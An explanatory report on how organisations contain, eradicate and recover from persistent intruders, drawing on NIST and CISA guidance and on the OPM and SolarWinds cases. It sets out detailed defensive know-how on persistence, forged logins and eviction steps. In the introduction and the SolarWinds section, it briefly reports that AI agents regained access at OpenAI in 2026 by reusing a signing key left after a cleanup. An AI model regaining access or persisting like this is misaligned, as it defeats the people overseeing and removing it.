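# Containment, eradication and recovery against persistent intruders

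## What containment, eradication and recovery mean in incident response

Incident response is the work an organisation does when it finds an intruder in its computer systems. Practitioners divide the part that deals with the intruder into three steps. Containment limits what the intruder can reach or do while still inside. Eradication removes all the intruder's footholds from the systems the organisation controls and closes the way in. A foothold is anything that lets an intruder act in a system or get back into it, such as a piece of malicious code, a stolen password or a supplier's connection. Recovery returns the systems to normal operation and confirms that people can trust them.

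A defender can clean only what it has found and what it controls. A team may rebuild forty machines and miss another, or rebuild all of them while the intruder still holds a key copied months earlier. The intruder may also be on systems the team has no authority to change. Organisations have had this problem repeatedly, from the US Office of Personnel Management in 2014 to OpenAI, where AI agents regained access in July 2026, days after a cleanup.

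### How a persistent intrusion works

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) writes response procedures for federal civilian agencies. Its *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2023) list seven tactics that responders should look for, which together describe fairly well how an intrusion unfolds.

An intrusion begins with initial access, which the intruder gains by sending a phishing email, exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing application, or logging in through a remote-access service. Once able to run commands on a machine, the intruder arranges to keep access through reboots, password changes, patches or partial cleaning, perhaps with a scheduled task that restarts the malicious code or with a valid account. Security people call this persistence.

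The first machine an intruder compromises often isn't the one they want. So the intruder collects credentials, for example by reading them from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins, and uses them to reach other machines. This is called lateral movement, and it can look much like ordinary administration. An intruder may push software through the organisation's own deployment tools or take over an employee's open remote session. The intruder also needs a channel for sending instructions to the compromised machines and getting results back, known as command and control. Intruders often use common network protocols for this channel so that it blends in with legitimate traffic. The last tactic on CISA's list is exfiltration, the theft of data.

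Real intrusions don't follow these stages in a simple sequence. An intruder who has reached ten machines may have set up persistence on three of them in three different ways, and responders who find one learn little about the other two. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in its *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (2016) that most targeted attacks in large campaigns "involve multiple types of well-concealed persistence mechanisms".

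Footholds also differ in what it takes to remove them. The most familiar kind is an implant, malicious code the intruder has planted. A common example is a web shell, a small script on a web server that runs whatever commands the intruder sends. Reimaging a machine, which means wiping it and reinstalling it from a copy known to be clean, removes most implants.

An intruder with a working login needs no malicious code, so removing malware does not shut them out. NIST gives the example of a directory, the system that holds an organisation's users and their permissions. If responders rebuild the directory but the intruder still has an account that can manage it, the intruder keeps access. The hiding places NIST names include service accounts (logins that programs use) with administrative rights and forgotten administrator accounts. The remedy is to disable the account or to rotate credentials,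 which means replacing passwords, keys and tokens so that stolen copies stop working.

Stolen signing keys are a worse version of the same problem. Many systems accept a login if it carries a digital signature from a trusted key. An intruder who has copied that key can forge logins for other people, and resetting those people's passwords doesn't stop the forgeries.

Edge devices, such as firewalls and VPN gateways, stand between a network and the internet. They often cannot run security monitoring software, so responders have less evidence to work with when they inspect one. Malicious code can also sit so deep in a machine that reinstalling the software does not remove it. CISA tells agencies to rebuild the hardware after intrusions that involve rootkits, which are tools that hide an intruder's presence at a low level of the system.

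Suppliers are the hardest case because a victim can cut a supplier's connection but can't remove an intruder from the supplier's network, which the victim doesn't own. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, note that service providers often have privileged access to their customers' systems, and tell organisations to plan for a provider being compromised.

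### The four-phase cycle of 2012

NIST published Revision 2 of its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, Special Publication 800-61, in August 2012, and it remained current until April 2025. The guide divides incident response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, in which the team writes up what happened and improves its preparation. Responders who are removing malware often go back to detection to see whether it has infected other machines. This is part of scoping, which means finding out which machines, accounts and keys an intruder has touched.

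On containment, the guide asks organisations to decide their strategy for each major type of incident in advance, using six criteria:

- the potential damage to resources, or theft of them
- the need to preserve evidence
- the availability of services, including services to outsiders
- the time and resources that the strategy takes
- its effectiveness, since containment may be partial or full
- its duration, which could be four hours for an emergency workaround, two weeks for a temporary one, or permanent

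These pull against each other. Unplugging a payments server is quick and fairly thorough, and it also stops the payments.

Some organisations delay containment so that they can watch the intruder. NIST accepted this only if the organisation redirected the intruder into a sandbox, an isolated environment, and consulted its lawyers first. An organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the intruder uses its machine to attack someone else. Delay also "is dangerous because an attacker could escalate unauthorized access or compromise other systems", according to NIST's guide. But acting too early can warn an intruder whose reach nobody has yet mapped. The Office of Personnel Management had to weigh these risks in 2014.

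Containment can also cause damage. The guide describes a malicious process that regularly pings another machine. When responders disconnect the infected machine, the pings fail, which triggers the process to overwrite or encrypt everything on the hard drive.

The guide covers eradication and recovery in only four paragraphs. Eradication means deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing every vulnerability the intruder exploited, on all affected machines in the organisation. NIST thought eradication was unnecessary for some incidents and could happen during recovery for others. Recovery means restoring systems from clean backups or rebuilding them from scratch, installing patches, changing passwords and tightening the network's outer defences. NIST left out more detailed advice because the actions depend on the operating system and the application.

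Under the guide, recovery succeeds when administrators "confirm that the systems are functioning normally", but a server with a working backdoor also functions normally. NIST noted that attackers often hit the same resource again, which is one reason to step up logging and monitoring during recovery. However, the four paragraphs contain no separate step for showing that the intruder has gone.

### What Revision 3 changed

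Nelson and colleagues rewrote the guide completely for Revision 3. Their reason was that the old cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and when recovery usually took a day or two. Now it often takes weeks or months. (This may be a little hard on the old guide, which already allowed that recovery from a large incident could take months.)

The new version is built on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general catalogue of security outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. An outcome is a statement of what should be true, with no instructions for getting there. The old phase of containment, eradication and recovery now falls under Respond and Recover, and its lessons feed into the part of Identify that deals with improvement. Containing, eradicating and restoring each have outcomes of their own, all of high priority.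 The ones that bear most on a persistent intruder are these, with the advice that Nelson and colleagues attach to them:

| Step | Outcome | Attached advice |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | RS.AN-08: estimate the incident's magnitude and validate the estimate | Look for signs of persistence on known targets and on other potential targets |
| Containment | RS.MI-01: "Incidents are contained" | Let staff choose containment actions by hand, even where some are automatic |
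| Eradication | RS.MI-02: "Incidents are eradicated" | Identify all affected hosts and services in the organisation |
| Before restoring | RC.RP-03: "The integrity of backups and other restoration assets is verified" before anyone restores from them | Check for indicators of compromise and file corruption |
| After restoring | RC.RP-05: "The integrity of restored assets is verified", with services back and normal operation confirmed | Check for indicators of compromise and fix root causes before production use |
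| Closing | RC.RP-06: "The end of incident recovery is declared based on criteria" | Write an after-action report |

The two outcomes on integrity are a real improvement. The 2012 guidance only implied that backups should be checked, through the phrase "clean backups". The new outcomes require one check before restoration and another after it.

A restored server that passes a check for indicators of compromise has no known traces of an intruder, but an intruder may still be there. Indicators are traces that suggest an intrusion, such as the internet address of a command server or a known malicious file, and a search finds only those that somebody has already learned to recognise. CISA cautions that intruders can bring in new tools, or alter the ones they have, to get around responses built on indicators. Nelson and colleagues seem to accept this limit for the worst cases. They write that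 when the intruder is highly sophisticated and the full range of their tactics remains unknown, the victim may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system.

Revision 3 also leaves organisations to choose their own criteria for declaring recovery over. It refers readers to the 2016 recovery guide, which has more detail. In that guide, NIST asked for two things before recovery starts in earnest: basic knowledge of what the intruder wants (or an expert's confirmation that the aim is not apparent), and high confidence that the team knows how the intruder keeps access or that the intruder isn't trying to keep it. Without them, recovery has a high chance of failing, but ransomware or a threat to destroy data may force a team to start anyway.

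NIST conceded that complete recovery is often impossible or impractical within a reasonable time. Its example is an organisation that cannot tell which of its stored virtual machine images the intruder has tampered with. It might set up automatic detection to flag affected systems in future and then declare the recovery finished. This is sensible for a business, but an organisation that follows the guidance could still have the intruder's footholds in its stored images.

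Step-by-step procedures are now in other documents. Nelson and colleagues judged it "no longer feasible" to keep such detail current in a single static publication, and they point to CISA's playbooks as examples. In July 2025, CISA announced a tool that combines Playbook-NG, a web application for drawing up response plans, with COUN7ER, a database of countermeasures matched to intruders' techniques (*Eviction Strategies Tool Released*). Eviction here means a planned operation that removes all known footholds at about the same time, as the US government attempted after the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020.

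Incident response documents use these terms slightly differently. Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing an incident from expanding. CISA describes the objective of containment as limiting damage "by removing the adversary's access", which sounds more like eradication. The narrower definition, from Nelson and colleagues, is more useful because it distinguishes an intruder who currently cannot get any further from one who is gone.

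### One compromised server

Suppose a company runs an online shop on a single web server. An analyst notices that the server contacts an unfamiliar address every few minutes, all night. The logs suggest that an intruder exploited an unpatched flaw in the shop software two weeks ago and left a web shell. The server also stores the password for a service account that it uses to copy files to a backup machine.

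The team starts with containment. Following CISA's list of activities, it images the server's disk and memory as evidence, isolates the server from the rest of the network, blocks the unfamiliar address at the firewall, and changes the service account's password. The shop is now offline unless the company has a spare server, so a manager has to agree to the lost sales. The web shell is still on the disk, but the intruder can no longer reach it.

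Before eradication, CISA wants responders to account for all means of persistent access, so the team checks the backup machine and anything else that would have accepted the stolen password. Then they reimage the web server from a trusted copy, patch the flaw and delete any accounts the intruder created. Next, CISA has responders look for signs of re-entry (an intruder's return by an old foothold or a new one) and move on to recovery only if they see none. If they find any, they contain the activity and go back to the analysis.

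For recovery, the team needs the shop's files and order records from a backup. The intruder seems to have arrived two weeks ago, so a copy from three weeks ago should be safe, though it lacks the recent orders. The team checks that copy for indicators of compromise, restores it, tests both the shop and its security controls, and reconnects the server with extra monitoring. CISA also suggests considering an independent review at this point.

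The team did everything properly, but its work could still have failed if it had the wrong date for the break-in or an incomplete list of affected machines. If the intruder got in five weeks ago, restoring the three-week-old backup may also restore the web shell. If the intruder had already used the service account to reach a machine that nobody examined, they are still one hop away from the cleaned shop. CISA warns that intruders with several backdoors can "hop back into 'clean' areas" when the eradication is badly organised or not strict enough. Nelson and colleagues similarly warn that superficial scoping can let an incident "continue indefinitely on other targets" without the organisation's knowledge.

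### Three meanings of "recovered"

When the company announces that it has recovered, it could mean any of the following:

1. **Service is back.** The shop takes orders again. Customers can see this for themselves, and it is close to what the 2012 guide asked administrators to confirm.
2. **The company's own systems are verified clean.** Someone has examined the machines, accounts and keys that the company controls and found no remaining foothold. The integrity checks in Revision 3 aim at this, and they are only as good as the scoping behind them.
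3. **The intruder has lost all access everywhere.** This takes in suppliers, other victims and the intruder's own machines, from which the next attempt would come. A single defender usually has no means of checking it. Revision 3 has no outcome for it either, and its advice on eradication covers hosts and services "within the organization".

Containment, eradication and recovery can progress independently rather than as successive steps. Police could seize every machine an intruder uses while the victim's systems are still down, and a company can restore service within hours on systems that it never verifies are free of the intruder. NIST wrote in 2016 that recovery is better understood as a matter of degree than as "a binary state of recovered or not recovered", with different systems at different points. This describes the gradual return of services well, but it doesn't address whether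 an intruder still has access.

This report applies the definitions of containment, eradication and recovery separately to the cases from 2014 to 2026, because an organisation can meet one and fail another. Hugging Face, for instance, had to carry out its recovery in July 2026 while the source of the attack was still running.

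## The US Office of Personnel Management, 2014–2015: one intruder removed while another stayed

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is roughly the US government's human resources department. In 2014 it held the files from background investigations, which can cover the finances, drug use and mental health treatment of people who need a security clearance. Intruders stole the records of more than 21 million people. As far as anyone knows, they took all of these records after OPM had carried out an eviction that it believed had worked. Security specialists widely attribute the theft to hackers working for the Chinese government, which denied responsibility.

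The fullest public account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), written by the committee's Republican majority staff. The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, refused to support it.

### Ten weeks of watching

On 20 March 2014, US-CERT, the computer emergency team of the Department of Homeland Security, told OPM that data was leaving its network. According to Krebs on Security (2016), a security news site that summarised the committee's findings, OPM and US-CERT chose to monitor the intruder's movements and gather counterintelligence rather than shut the intruder out. The committee calls this intruder X1.

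While OPM was monitoring X1, the intruder stole documents about the systems that held the background investigation files. A witness who had worked on the response told the committee that the documents would give an attacker "more familiarity with how the systems are architected". Some may also have contained account names, machine names and network addresses.

OPM then saw X1 load keystroke loggers onto the workstations of several database administrators. A keystroke logger records everything a person types, including passwords, so X1 was probably close to getting into the files themselves. Jeff Wagner, who ran OPM's security operations, told investigators that "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone". He was now more worried about leaving them in too long.

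Officials called the removal operation the Big Bang. CBS News reported in *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack* that they planned it for a three-day weekend. The team reset administrative accounts, created new accounts for users whose accounts X1 had compromised, and took compromised systems offline. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the operation to 27 May, 68 days after the warning, and counts it as a success against X1.

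### The intruder nobody was watching

On 7 May, twenty days before the Big Bang, another intruder, whom the committee called X2, logged in to OPM's network. X2 posed as an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations for OPM, and used the contractor's OPM credentials. X2 installed malware and created a backdoor. OPM was monitoring its network for an intruder at the time but did not detect X2, so the Big Bang left X2's foothold in place.

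In June, X2 opened a remote desktop session to servers that supported background investigations, and probably reached OPM's mainframe. The thefts followed over the next nine months:

| When | What X2 took | Whose records |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2014 | Background investigation files | 21.5 million people |
| December 2014 | Personnel records | 4.2 million current and former federal employees |
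| Around 26 March 2015 | Fingerprints | 5.6 million of the 21.5 million |

(Many people were in both of the larger groups, so the figures can't be added together.)

Some of this happened on systems that OPM did not run. The personnel records were in a Department of the Interior data centre, which X2 reached through OPM's network. On 5 June, nine days after the Big Bang, an intruder also installed malware on one of KeyPoint's web servers. Even a perfect cleanup of OPM's machines would not have removed that malware. Nobody seems to have established how X2 obtained the contractor's login. FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015) quotes an official timeline that lists the method as "unknown".

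On 11 July 2014, after press reports of the X1 intrusion, OPM (2014) announced that neither it nor US-CERT had identified any loss of personally identifiable information. It credited "constant monitoring systems" with alerting its leadership to the intrusion. The statement may have been accurate about what OPM had identified, but X2 began removing the background investigation files that same month.

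OPM found X2 on 15 April 2015, 323 days after the Big Bang. A contractor on its security team had noticed traffic to opmsecurity.org, a domain someone had registered a year earlier under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's alter ego. The malware was disguised as part of a McAfee antivirus product. Brendan Saulsbury, another contractor on the response, recognized it because OPM didn't use McAfee, according to Dark Reading's *OPM Data Breach*. US-CERT then loaded the details into Einstein, the government's intrusion-detection system, and within two days found that the personnel records were at risk too. On 23 April, US-CERT found signs of the December theft in stored records of network traffic.

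By the definitions in the previous section, OPM had eradicated X1's known footholds by the end of May 2014. Its services were running, so it would have met the 2012 test for recovery, which is that systems function normally. But its systems were still compromised, and nothing OPM did that summer showed whether they were clean.

### The case for waiting

OPM's plan resembled one that Jim Aldridge of Mandiant, an incident response company, had recommended in *Remediating Targeted-threat Intrusions* (2012). Aldridge was arguing against what he called the "whack-a-mole" approach, in which responders clean each infected machine as soon as they find it. He thought this worked against automated malware, which doesn't notice what the defenders are doing. Against a person who does notice, he expected it to go wrong in a predictable way:

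1. The team blocks the command addresses it knows about, resets the passwords it knows are stolen, and rebuilds the infected machines it has found.
2. The intruder sees which machines went dark and works out which tools and channels the defenders can recognise.
3. The intruder comes back through a machine the team hasn't found, and avoids everything the team would recognise.
4. The team believes it has finished, and typically stays blind until an outsider, such as the police, reports another compromise.

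Some intruders give each piece of malware its own command addresses, so that losing one piece doesn't expose the others.

Aldridge's alternative is to scope first and remove everything together. Until then, administrators should not change compromised passwords, block command servers or rebuild machines. He estimated that preparation usually takes four to eight weeks and the removal itself 24 to 48 hours. (The SolarWinds case in the next section shows the detailed steps.)

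Aldridge made an exception for criminals stealing cash from a bank almost in real time. The bank should act immediately, because the theft does more damage than alerting the criminals would. Responders may also cut off particular systems early, accepting the risk of a longer intrusion, when an intruder is almost certainly about to steal information whose loss would be severe. Experienced teams that can see most of their network can skip the long preparation, since they often catch an intruder before any lateral movement. Once a full removal is complete, Aldridge wanted defenders to respond at once to any new sign of the intruder.

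Aldridge's evidence is Mandiant's experience with its clients. He gave no figures comparing the two approaches, and Mandiant sells the kind of help his plan requires. The mechanism is still plausible, and government agencies later gave similar advice. However, NIST's guide had warned against delaying containment only three months before Aldridge's plan.

### The mistakes in AA20-245A

In September 2020 the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint advisory, AA20-245A, under the title *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020). The order of work it recommends is to collect evidence first and then to mitigate without "tipping off the adversary", as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020) put it in its summary. The advisory also lists common mistakes in handling an incident:

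- cleaning affected systems before anyone has saved the evidence, which destroys the contents of memory and may prompt the intruder to change methods
- touching the intruder's servers, for example by pinging them or browsing to them, which can reveal that someone has noticed
- blocking those servers too early, when the intruder can cheaply set up new ones and the defenders lose sight of the traffic
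- resetting credentials too early, when the intruder probably holds several sets and may have the whole directory
- failing to collect or keep the logs that would show who got into which systems
- discussing the response over the same network that the intruder has compromised
- fixing the symptoms and not the cause, for instance by blocking an address without finding out what the malicious program is or how it arrived

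The first four are things that a hurried team does too soon, and they largely repeat Aldridge's argument. OPM seems to have avoided most of them, since it watched X1 for weeks and then removed it in one operation. It did much worse on logs. According to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), the committee concluded that nobody will ever know for certain which documents the attackers took, because of security gaps and inadequate logging.

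### What the watching gained and cost

Watching helped OPM only against X1. OPM learned enough about X1's movements to remove all the known footholds at the same time, and it saw the keystroke loggers in time to act before X1 reached the investigation files. The committee's timeline shows no later return by X1.

The Big Bang looks less impressive if X1 and X2 were working together. The House Oversight Committee concluded that the two intrusions were "likely connected and possibly coordinated" because they had the same target and were similar in sophistication and timing. That evidence is circumstantial, but if the committee is right, the Big Bang closed only one of the attackers' ways in.

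The main harm from monitoring X1 was the theft of the documents. If X1 passed them to X2, X2 had a guide to the systems it was about to search, though the public record doesn't show that this happened. The monitoring also took up the time of people who might have found X2, whose first known login came almost seven weeks into it.

Aldridge's exception for severe harm might have justified acting sooner, but it is hard to apply to documents. Unlike stolen money, the technical manuals OPM was losing had a value that depended on what an attacker would do with them later. Officials acted when the investigation files themselves seemed to be in danger. That fits the exception reasonably well if the manuals mattered little, but the committee thought they were very important and described them as essentially a "roadmap" to OPM's systems and key users.

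One argument for the delay is that X1 was already well established. The committee found activity connected with the stolen documents as early as November 2013, so a team that took a few machines offline in March 2014 might well have missed others and alerted X1. The committee argued that OPM could have delayed, reduced or perhaps prevented the theft of personal data if it had put basic controls in place and deployed better security tools faster once it knew what the hackers wanted. This criticism is mostly about how OPM used the time, and it can hold even if OPM was right not to remove X1 in March.

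Beth Cobert, OPM's director in 2016, disagreed with much of the report and said it did not fully reflect the agency's current state. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) puts more weight on contractors, whose security requirements the Democrats considered inadequate. Cummings also argued that nobody in the intelligence community or elsewhere had detected the attackers, and that only tools OPM had deployed caught them. His account fits X2 but not X1, because US-CERT warned OPM about X1 in March 2014.

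### Would immediate removal have found X2?

A cleanup on 21 March 2014, the day after the warning, would almost certainly not have removed X2, whose foothold of 7 May did not yet exist. The committee traced activity from the same campaign back to December 2013, but OPM identified that activity only in April 2015. The committee also dates the first known intrusion into OPM's network to July 2012, based on malware that OPM found in 2015. Ten weeks of scoping missed all this, so a quick cleanup would probably have missed it too.

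Early removal might also have stopped X1 from taking some of the documents, and X2 might then have needed longer to find the files. But it would not have cancelled the contractor's login. Somebody registered opmsecurity.org in April 2014, so preparations for X2's operation were apparently under way before the foothold existed. If the two intruders were coordinating, X2 would have learned from the removal of X1 in March that OPM was alert.

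Two-factor authentication might have kept X2 out. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a smart card or a one-time code, so a stolen password alone is not enough. Federal agencies were already supposed to use it for remote logins, and Aldridge lists it among the measures many organisations introduce while preparing to remove an intruder. OPM adopted it in early 2015. The committee concluded that this step "would have precluded continued access by the intruder".

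The committee's own dates suggest that this claim is too strong. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dates the change to two-factor authentication to January 2015 and describes it as "unknowingly halting certain adversarial control". But X2's malware was still contacting its command server in March, and the fingerprint data left the network around 26 March. Two-factor authentication probably blocked the stolen login but not the backdoor, which didn't need a login. If it had been in place before 7 May 2014, it could have blocked the session X2 used to install the backdoor, but once the backdoor was installed, someone also had to find the malware.

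A complete password change would have had a similar effect. Aldridge advised organisations to change every password, even for accounts nobody suspects, if an intruder has had privileged access to the central directory, partly in case the investigation misses a backdoor. The measures CBS News lists for the Big Bang cover only administrative accounts and users OPM knew to be compromised, so a contractor's account that nobody suspected could have kept its old password.

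Both measures work against an intruder the defenders don't know about, the case in which Aldridge's plan is weakest. He wrote it for organisations that are new to targeted intrusions and can see little of their own networks. These organisations need the most time for scoping and are also the most likely to get it wrong. (The section on mathematical models covers the chance of missing a foothold.) Aldridge describes the day after a successful removal as a "clean slate" with "zero compromised systems", but only if the investigation found the full extent of the compromise. OPM was confident about its removal even though another intruder was still in its network.

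TaoSecurity's *My Federal Government Security Crash Program* (2015), a blog post published the month OPM announced the breach, argued that agencies should find the intruders already inside before working to keep new ones out. OPM's experience supports this only in part, because two-factor authentication hampered X2 before anyone knew X2 was there. But OPM had to detect the backdoor before it could remove it, and that required better tools. When OPM ran a product from the security company Cylance in 2015, the result "lit up like a Christmas tree", according to an engineer the committee quoted. With the equipment it had in 2014, OPM probably would not have found X2 even if it had kept watching for another ten weeks.

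## SolarWinds, 2020–2021: the US government's plan for removing an intruder in one operation

The 2014 eviction at OPM involved a single agency and took a long weekend. In 2020, Russian intelligence compromised nine federal agencies in one campaign, and CISA wrote a common plan for removing the intruder. The plan lists the steps of the whole operation in order, including which password to reset twice.

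### A tampered update

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reconstructs the intrusion. The intruder breached SolarWinds as early as January 2019, and in February 2020 began adding malicious code to a file that later went out with Orion updates. Customers could download those updates from late March to early June. The code stayed dormant for about two weeks, then contacted the intruder's servers, and the intruder chose which victims to pursue. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update, but that the intruder compromised fewer than 100. In the networks it chose, the intruder took over the systems that verify users' identities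 and used them to reach the victims' Microsoft cloud services. The US government attributed the campaign to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR.

A security company made the campaign public in December 2020. On 13 December, CISA issued emergency directive *ED 21-01*, ordering civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected Orion products immediately. Under the directive and its later supplements, an agency could rebuild Orion and return it to service if investigators could show that the tampered software had only made its automatic contact with the intruder's servers. If the intruder had gone further, the agency had to keep the affected machines disconnected and consult CISA before rebuilding them.

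### Why new passwords don't stop forged logins

Large organisations often let staff sign in once and then use many services. An identity server inside the organisation checks the user's password, and perhaps a one-time code, then issues a short statement of who the user is and signs it with a private key. A cloud service checks the signature and lets the user in without ever handling the password. This arrangement is called federation, and the statements often use the SAML format.

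An intruder with a copy of the signing key can forge these statements, and a new password makes no difference because the cloud service checks only the signature. Two-factor authentication doesn't help either, since the identity server does that check before it signs, and a forger bypasses the server. The defenders have to replace the key or stop the cloud service from accepting it. (At OpenAI in 2026, AI agents reused a signing key that a cleanup had left behind.)

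Windows networks have a similar weak point. Most of them run on Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of users and machines. Servers called domain controllers give each user a ticket after login, and other machines accept the ticket as proof of identity. The secret of one built-in account, krbtgt, protects all these tickets, so an intruder who has that secret can forge them.

If the intruder has administrator-level credentials or the agency has found SAML abuse, fixing individual servers and accounts "will likely not lead to the adversary's removal from the network", according to CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021). The agency should assume that everything relying on the same identity system is compromised. If the intruder fully controls that system, the agency has to rebuild its identity services, and CISA thought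 rebuilding the whole environment would often be safest against this intruder.

### Before the eviction

CISA published the guidance, numbered AR21-134A, on 14 May 2021, five months after its first order. It had already warned leaders in March that the intruder had created backdoors so it could return, and that full eviction would be "costly, highly challenging, and complex" (*Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, 2021). Agencies where the intruder had gone beyond the first contact had until 16 July to finish, or 90 days from finding the activity if they found it later.

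The first of the guidance's three phases is scoping and preparation. An agency first works out which machines, directories and cloud services accept the same accounts. It then lists every credential stored or used on the Orion server and traces which systems each one was used to access. If it can't confirm that all of this activity was harmless, it must assume the intruder held the most powerful administrator credentials on that server.

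CISA requires agencies to reset any account they cannot confirm is safe, so gaps in the evidence lead to more cleanup. This is a clear improvement on OPM's approach, which may have left an unsuspected contractor's login with its old password.

Preparation also includes a good deal of ordinary work:

- planning the operation on separate communication systems, in case the intruder is reading the agency's email
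- removing firewall rules that nobody can justify, and collecting more evidence from individual machines
- searching the Microsoft cloud for altered permissions and trust settings, with Sparrow (a free CISA tool) or something similar
- recording how the local network connects to the cloud, because the team will cut that link and later restore it
- arranging for every computer to stay switched on during the eviction, since a laptop in a drawer will miss the changes

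CISA admitted that the last item was tricky when many people were working from home. It suggested that laptops that reconnect late be confined to a small, isolated part of the network until someone has checked them.

An intruder might notice some of these preparations. OPM had kept quiet to avoid alerting the intruder, but by May 2021 the SVR had known for months that it had been found. The reason for doing everything in one operation seems to have been mainly technical in this case. If the team replaces only some of the secrets, the intruder can use an old one to steal the new ones.

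### Three to five days offline

CISA expected the eviction itself to keep an agency's network off the internet for three to five days, and it told agencies to follow the steps in order. In condensed form, they are:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
2. Reset the krbtgt account twice, and delete known malware while the resets spread through the network.
3. Check the software on network devices against the manufacturer's known good versions, reload it if possible and restart the devices.
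4. Cancel any two-factor token that nobody can account for.
5. Reimage every machine that the intruder altered.
6. Regain control of Active Directory by giving administrators separate accounts for separate tasks, for use only on dedicated workstations.
7. Rotate all the secrets, including the password of every account in the directory, the passwords and keys for network devices, and the secrets that generate two-factor codes.
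8. Cut the link between the local network and the Microsoft cloud, set up administrators who exist only in the cloud, and then revoke every existing cloud login token.
9. Restart all servers and workstations.
10. Verify that each task is complete on each system, and keep unfinished machines off the network.

The forged statements stop working at step 8 if the agency deals with the trust that makes its systems accept them. CISA told agencies to revoke federation arrangements they did not need and recommended avoiding federation wherever possible. Revoking tokens alone would have ended existing sessions, but an intruder who still had a trusted signing key could have started new ones.

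Step 5 includes a judgment call about which machines to reimage. CISA said a machine might not need reimaging if the intruder had read data on it but there was no sign of alteration. Skipping reimaging saves a lot of work, but it relies on the agency's records being good enough to show an alteration.

### Why the order matters

Most of the password changes come after the rebuilding because an intruder's code on a machine can capture a new password as its owner types it. Similarly, if an agency revokes cloud login tokens while the intruder still controls an administrator account, the intruder may issue new ones. Cleaning the cloud while it still accepts logins from a compromised identity server would also waste effort.

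The right time to reset the krbtgt account is less clear. Microsoft says its recovery teams reset it "after ensuring all back doors are closed", whereas CISA has agencies begin before they delete the malware. The difference is probably because CISA's plan disconnects the network first. An intruder on the internet then can't use a backdoor to fetch the new secret, so the team can start the slow reset early and clean machines while it waits.

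One reset isn't enough because Active Directory remembers the account's two most recent passwords, as CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* explains. Suppose the intruder has stolen password A:

| Moment | Current password | Previous password |
|---|---|---|
| Before the eviction | A (stolen) | an older one |
| After the first reset | B | A (stolen) |
| After the second reset | C | B |

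After the first reset, a domain controller could still use password A. The second reset pushes A out of the password history. Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* requires a ten-hour wait between the resets, which is the default lifetime of a ticket, or a longer wait if the organisation has lengthened that lifetime. By then, the tickets that legitimate users held before the first reset should have expired, so the second reset is less likely to lock those users out. In a large network, each reset can take a long time to reach every domain controller, which is one reason the operation lasts for days.

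Computers in the directory have their own passwords, which they normally change every 30 days. CISA told agencies to shorten this interval to two or three days during the eviction so that the old passwords would go out of use quickly.

None of these steps works alone. Microsoft warns that resetting the krbtgt password alone will probably not keep out an attacker who has already succeeded once. The intruder could use another foothold to steal the new password.

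### After reconnection

Senior leaders decide when to reconnect, based on their confidence in the work and a written assessment of the remaining risk. For the next 60 days, the agency restricts its administrator accounts further, for example by making special privileges expire after a set time. CISA expected this to disrupt normal business too.

Monitoring continues alongside that work, with no end date. CISA wanted agencies to stay alert through the "hours, days, and weeks" after reconnection because this intruder had shown "extreme patience with follow-on activity". A first month with no detected activity would therefore be weak evidence that the intruder had gone.

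Agencies also had to report to CISA what they had and had not done, and what risk they thought remained. Such a report is more honest than declaring the network clean, and more useful than OPM's July 2014 announcement, which gave no indication of how much OPM had been unable to see.

### How the agencies carried it out

Little public information is available on this. GAO reported that, as of August 2021, four agencies had finished the preparation and had either completed the eviction or planned to, in both cases "with deviations". Another four had finished only the preparation, and based on their own reports, CISA's rules did not require them to go further.

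GAO doesn't describe the deviations. They could be minor, such as a different way of restarting laptops, or major, such as an agency staying online throughout. The details matter because CISA had said that every step was necessary. Without them, nobody outside government can judge whether the plan worked as written, because it's unclear whether any agency followed it fully.

The agencies' evidence was also poor. GAO collected reports from 23 civilian agencies:

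- Five had seen suspicious activity on their networks and fourteen had not. The other four gave no answer or said the question didn't apply.
- Eleven had enough data to understand what might have happened in their cloud systems over the previous 180 days.
- Six said they did not have enough data to work out what had happened on their networks.

Even 180 days of logs was not enough. When CISA issued its order on 13 December 2020, those logs would have gone back only to mid-June, after distribution of the tampered updates had ended. Some agencies kept logs for 90 days and some kept none. An agency that found no suspicious activity may not have been compromised, or it may have lost the evidence before anyone looked.

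The response mainly affected agencies by taking people away from other work. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, rated the department's own security programme "not effective" for fiscal year 2021. According to the inspector general's *Evaluation of DHS' Information Security Program for Fiscal Year 2021* (2022), an official told the auditors that DHS had diverted resources to the SolarWinds response and recovery. DHS did worst on recovery, scoring two out of five, which means that it had written policies but didn't apply them consistently. The diversion may explain part of that, though the auditors also found old problems such as late security patches.

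A later audit by DHS OIG found that CISA had lacked backup communications, staff and secure space during the response. The lack of backup communications was a serious gap because agencies had to plan their evictions on systems the intruder couldn't read. CISA's cybersecurity division was still 38% understaffed in August 2022, according to FCW's *CISA still has work to do to fix agency weaknesses* (2023), which reported on the same audit.

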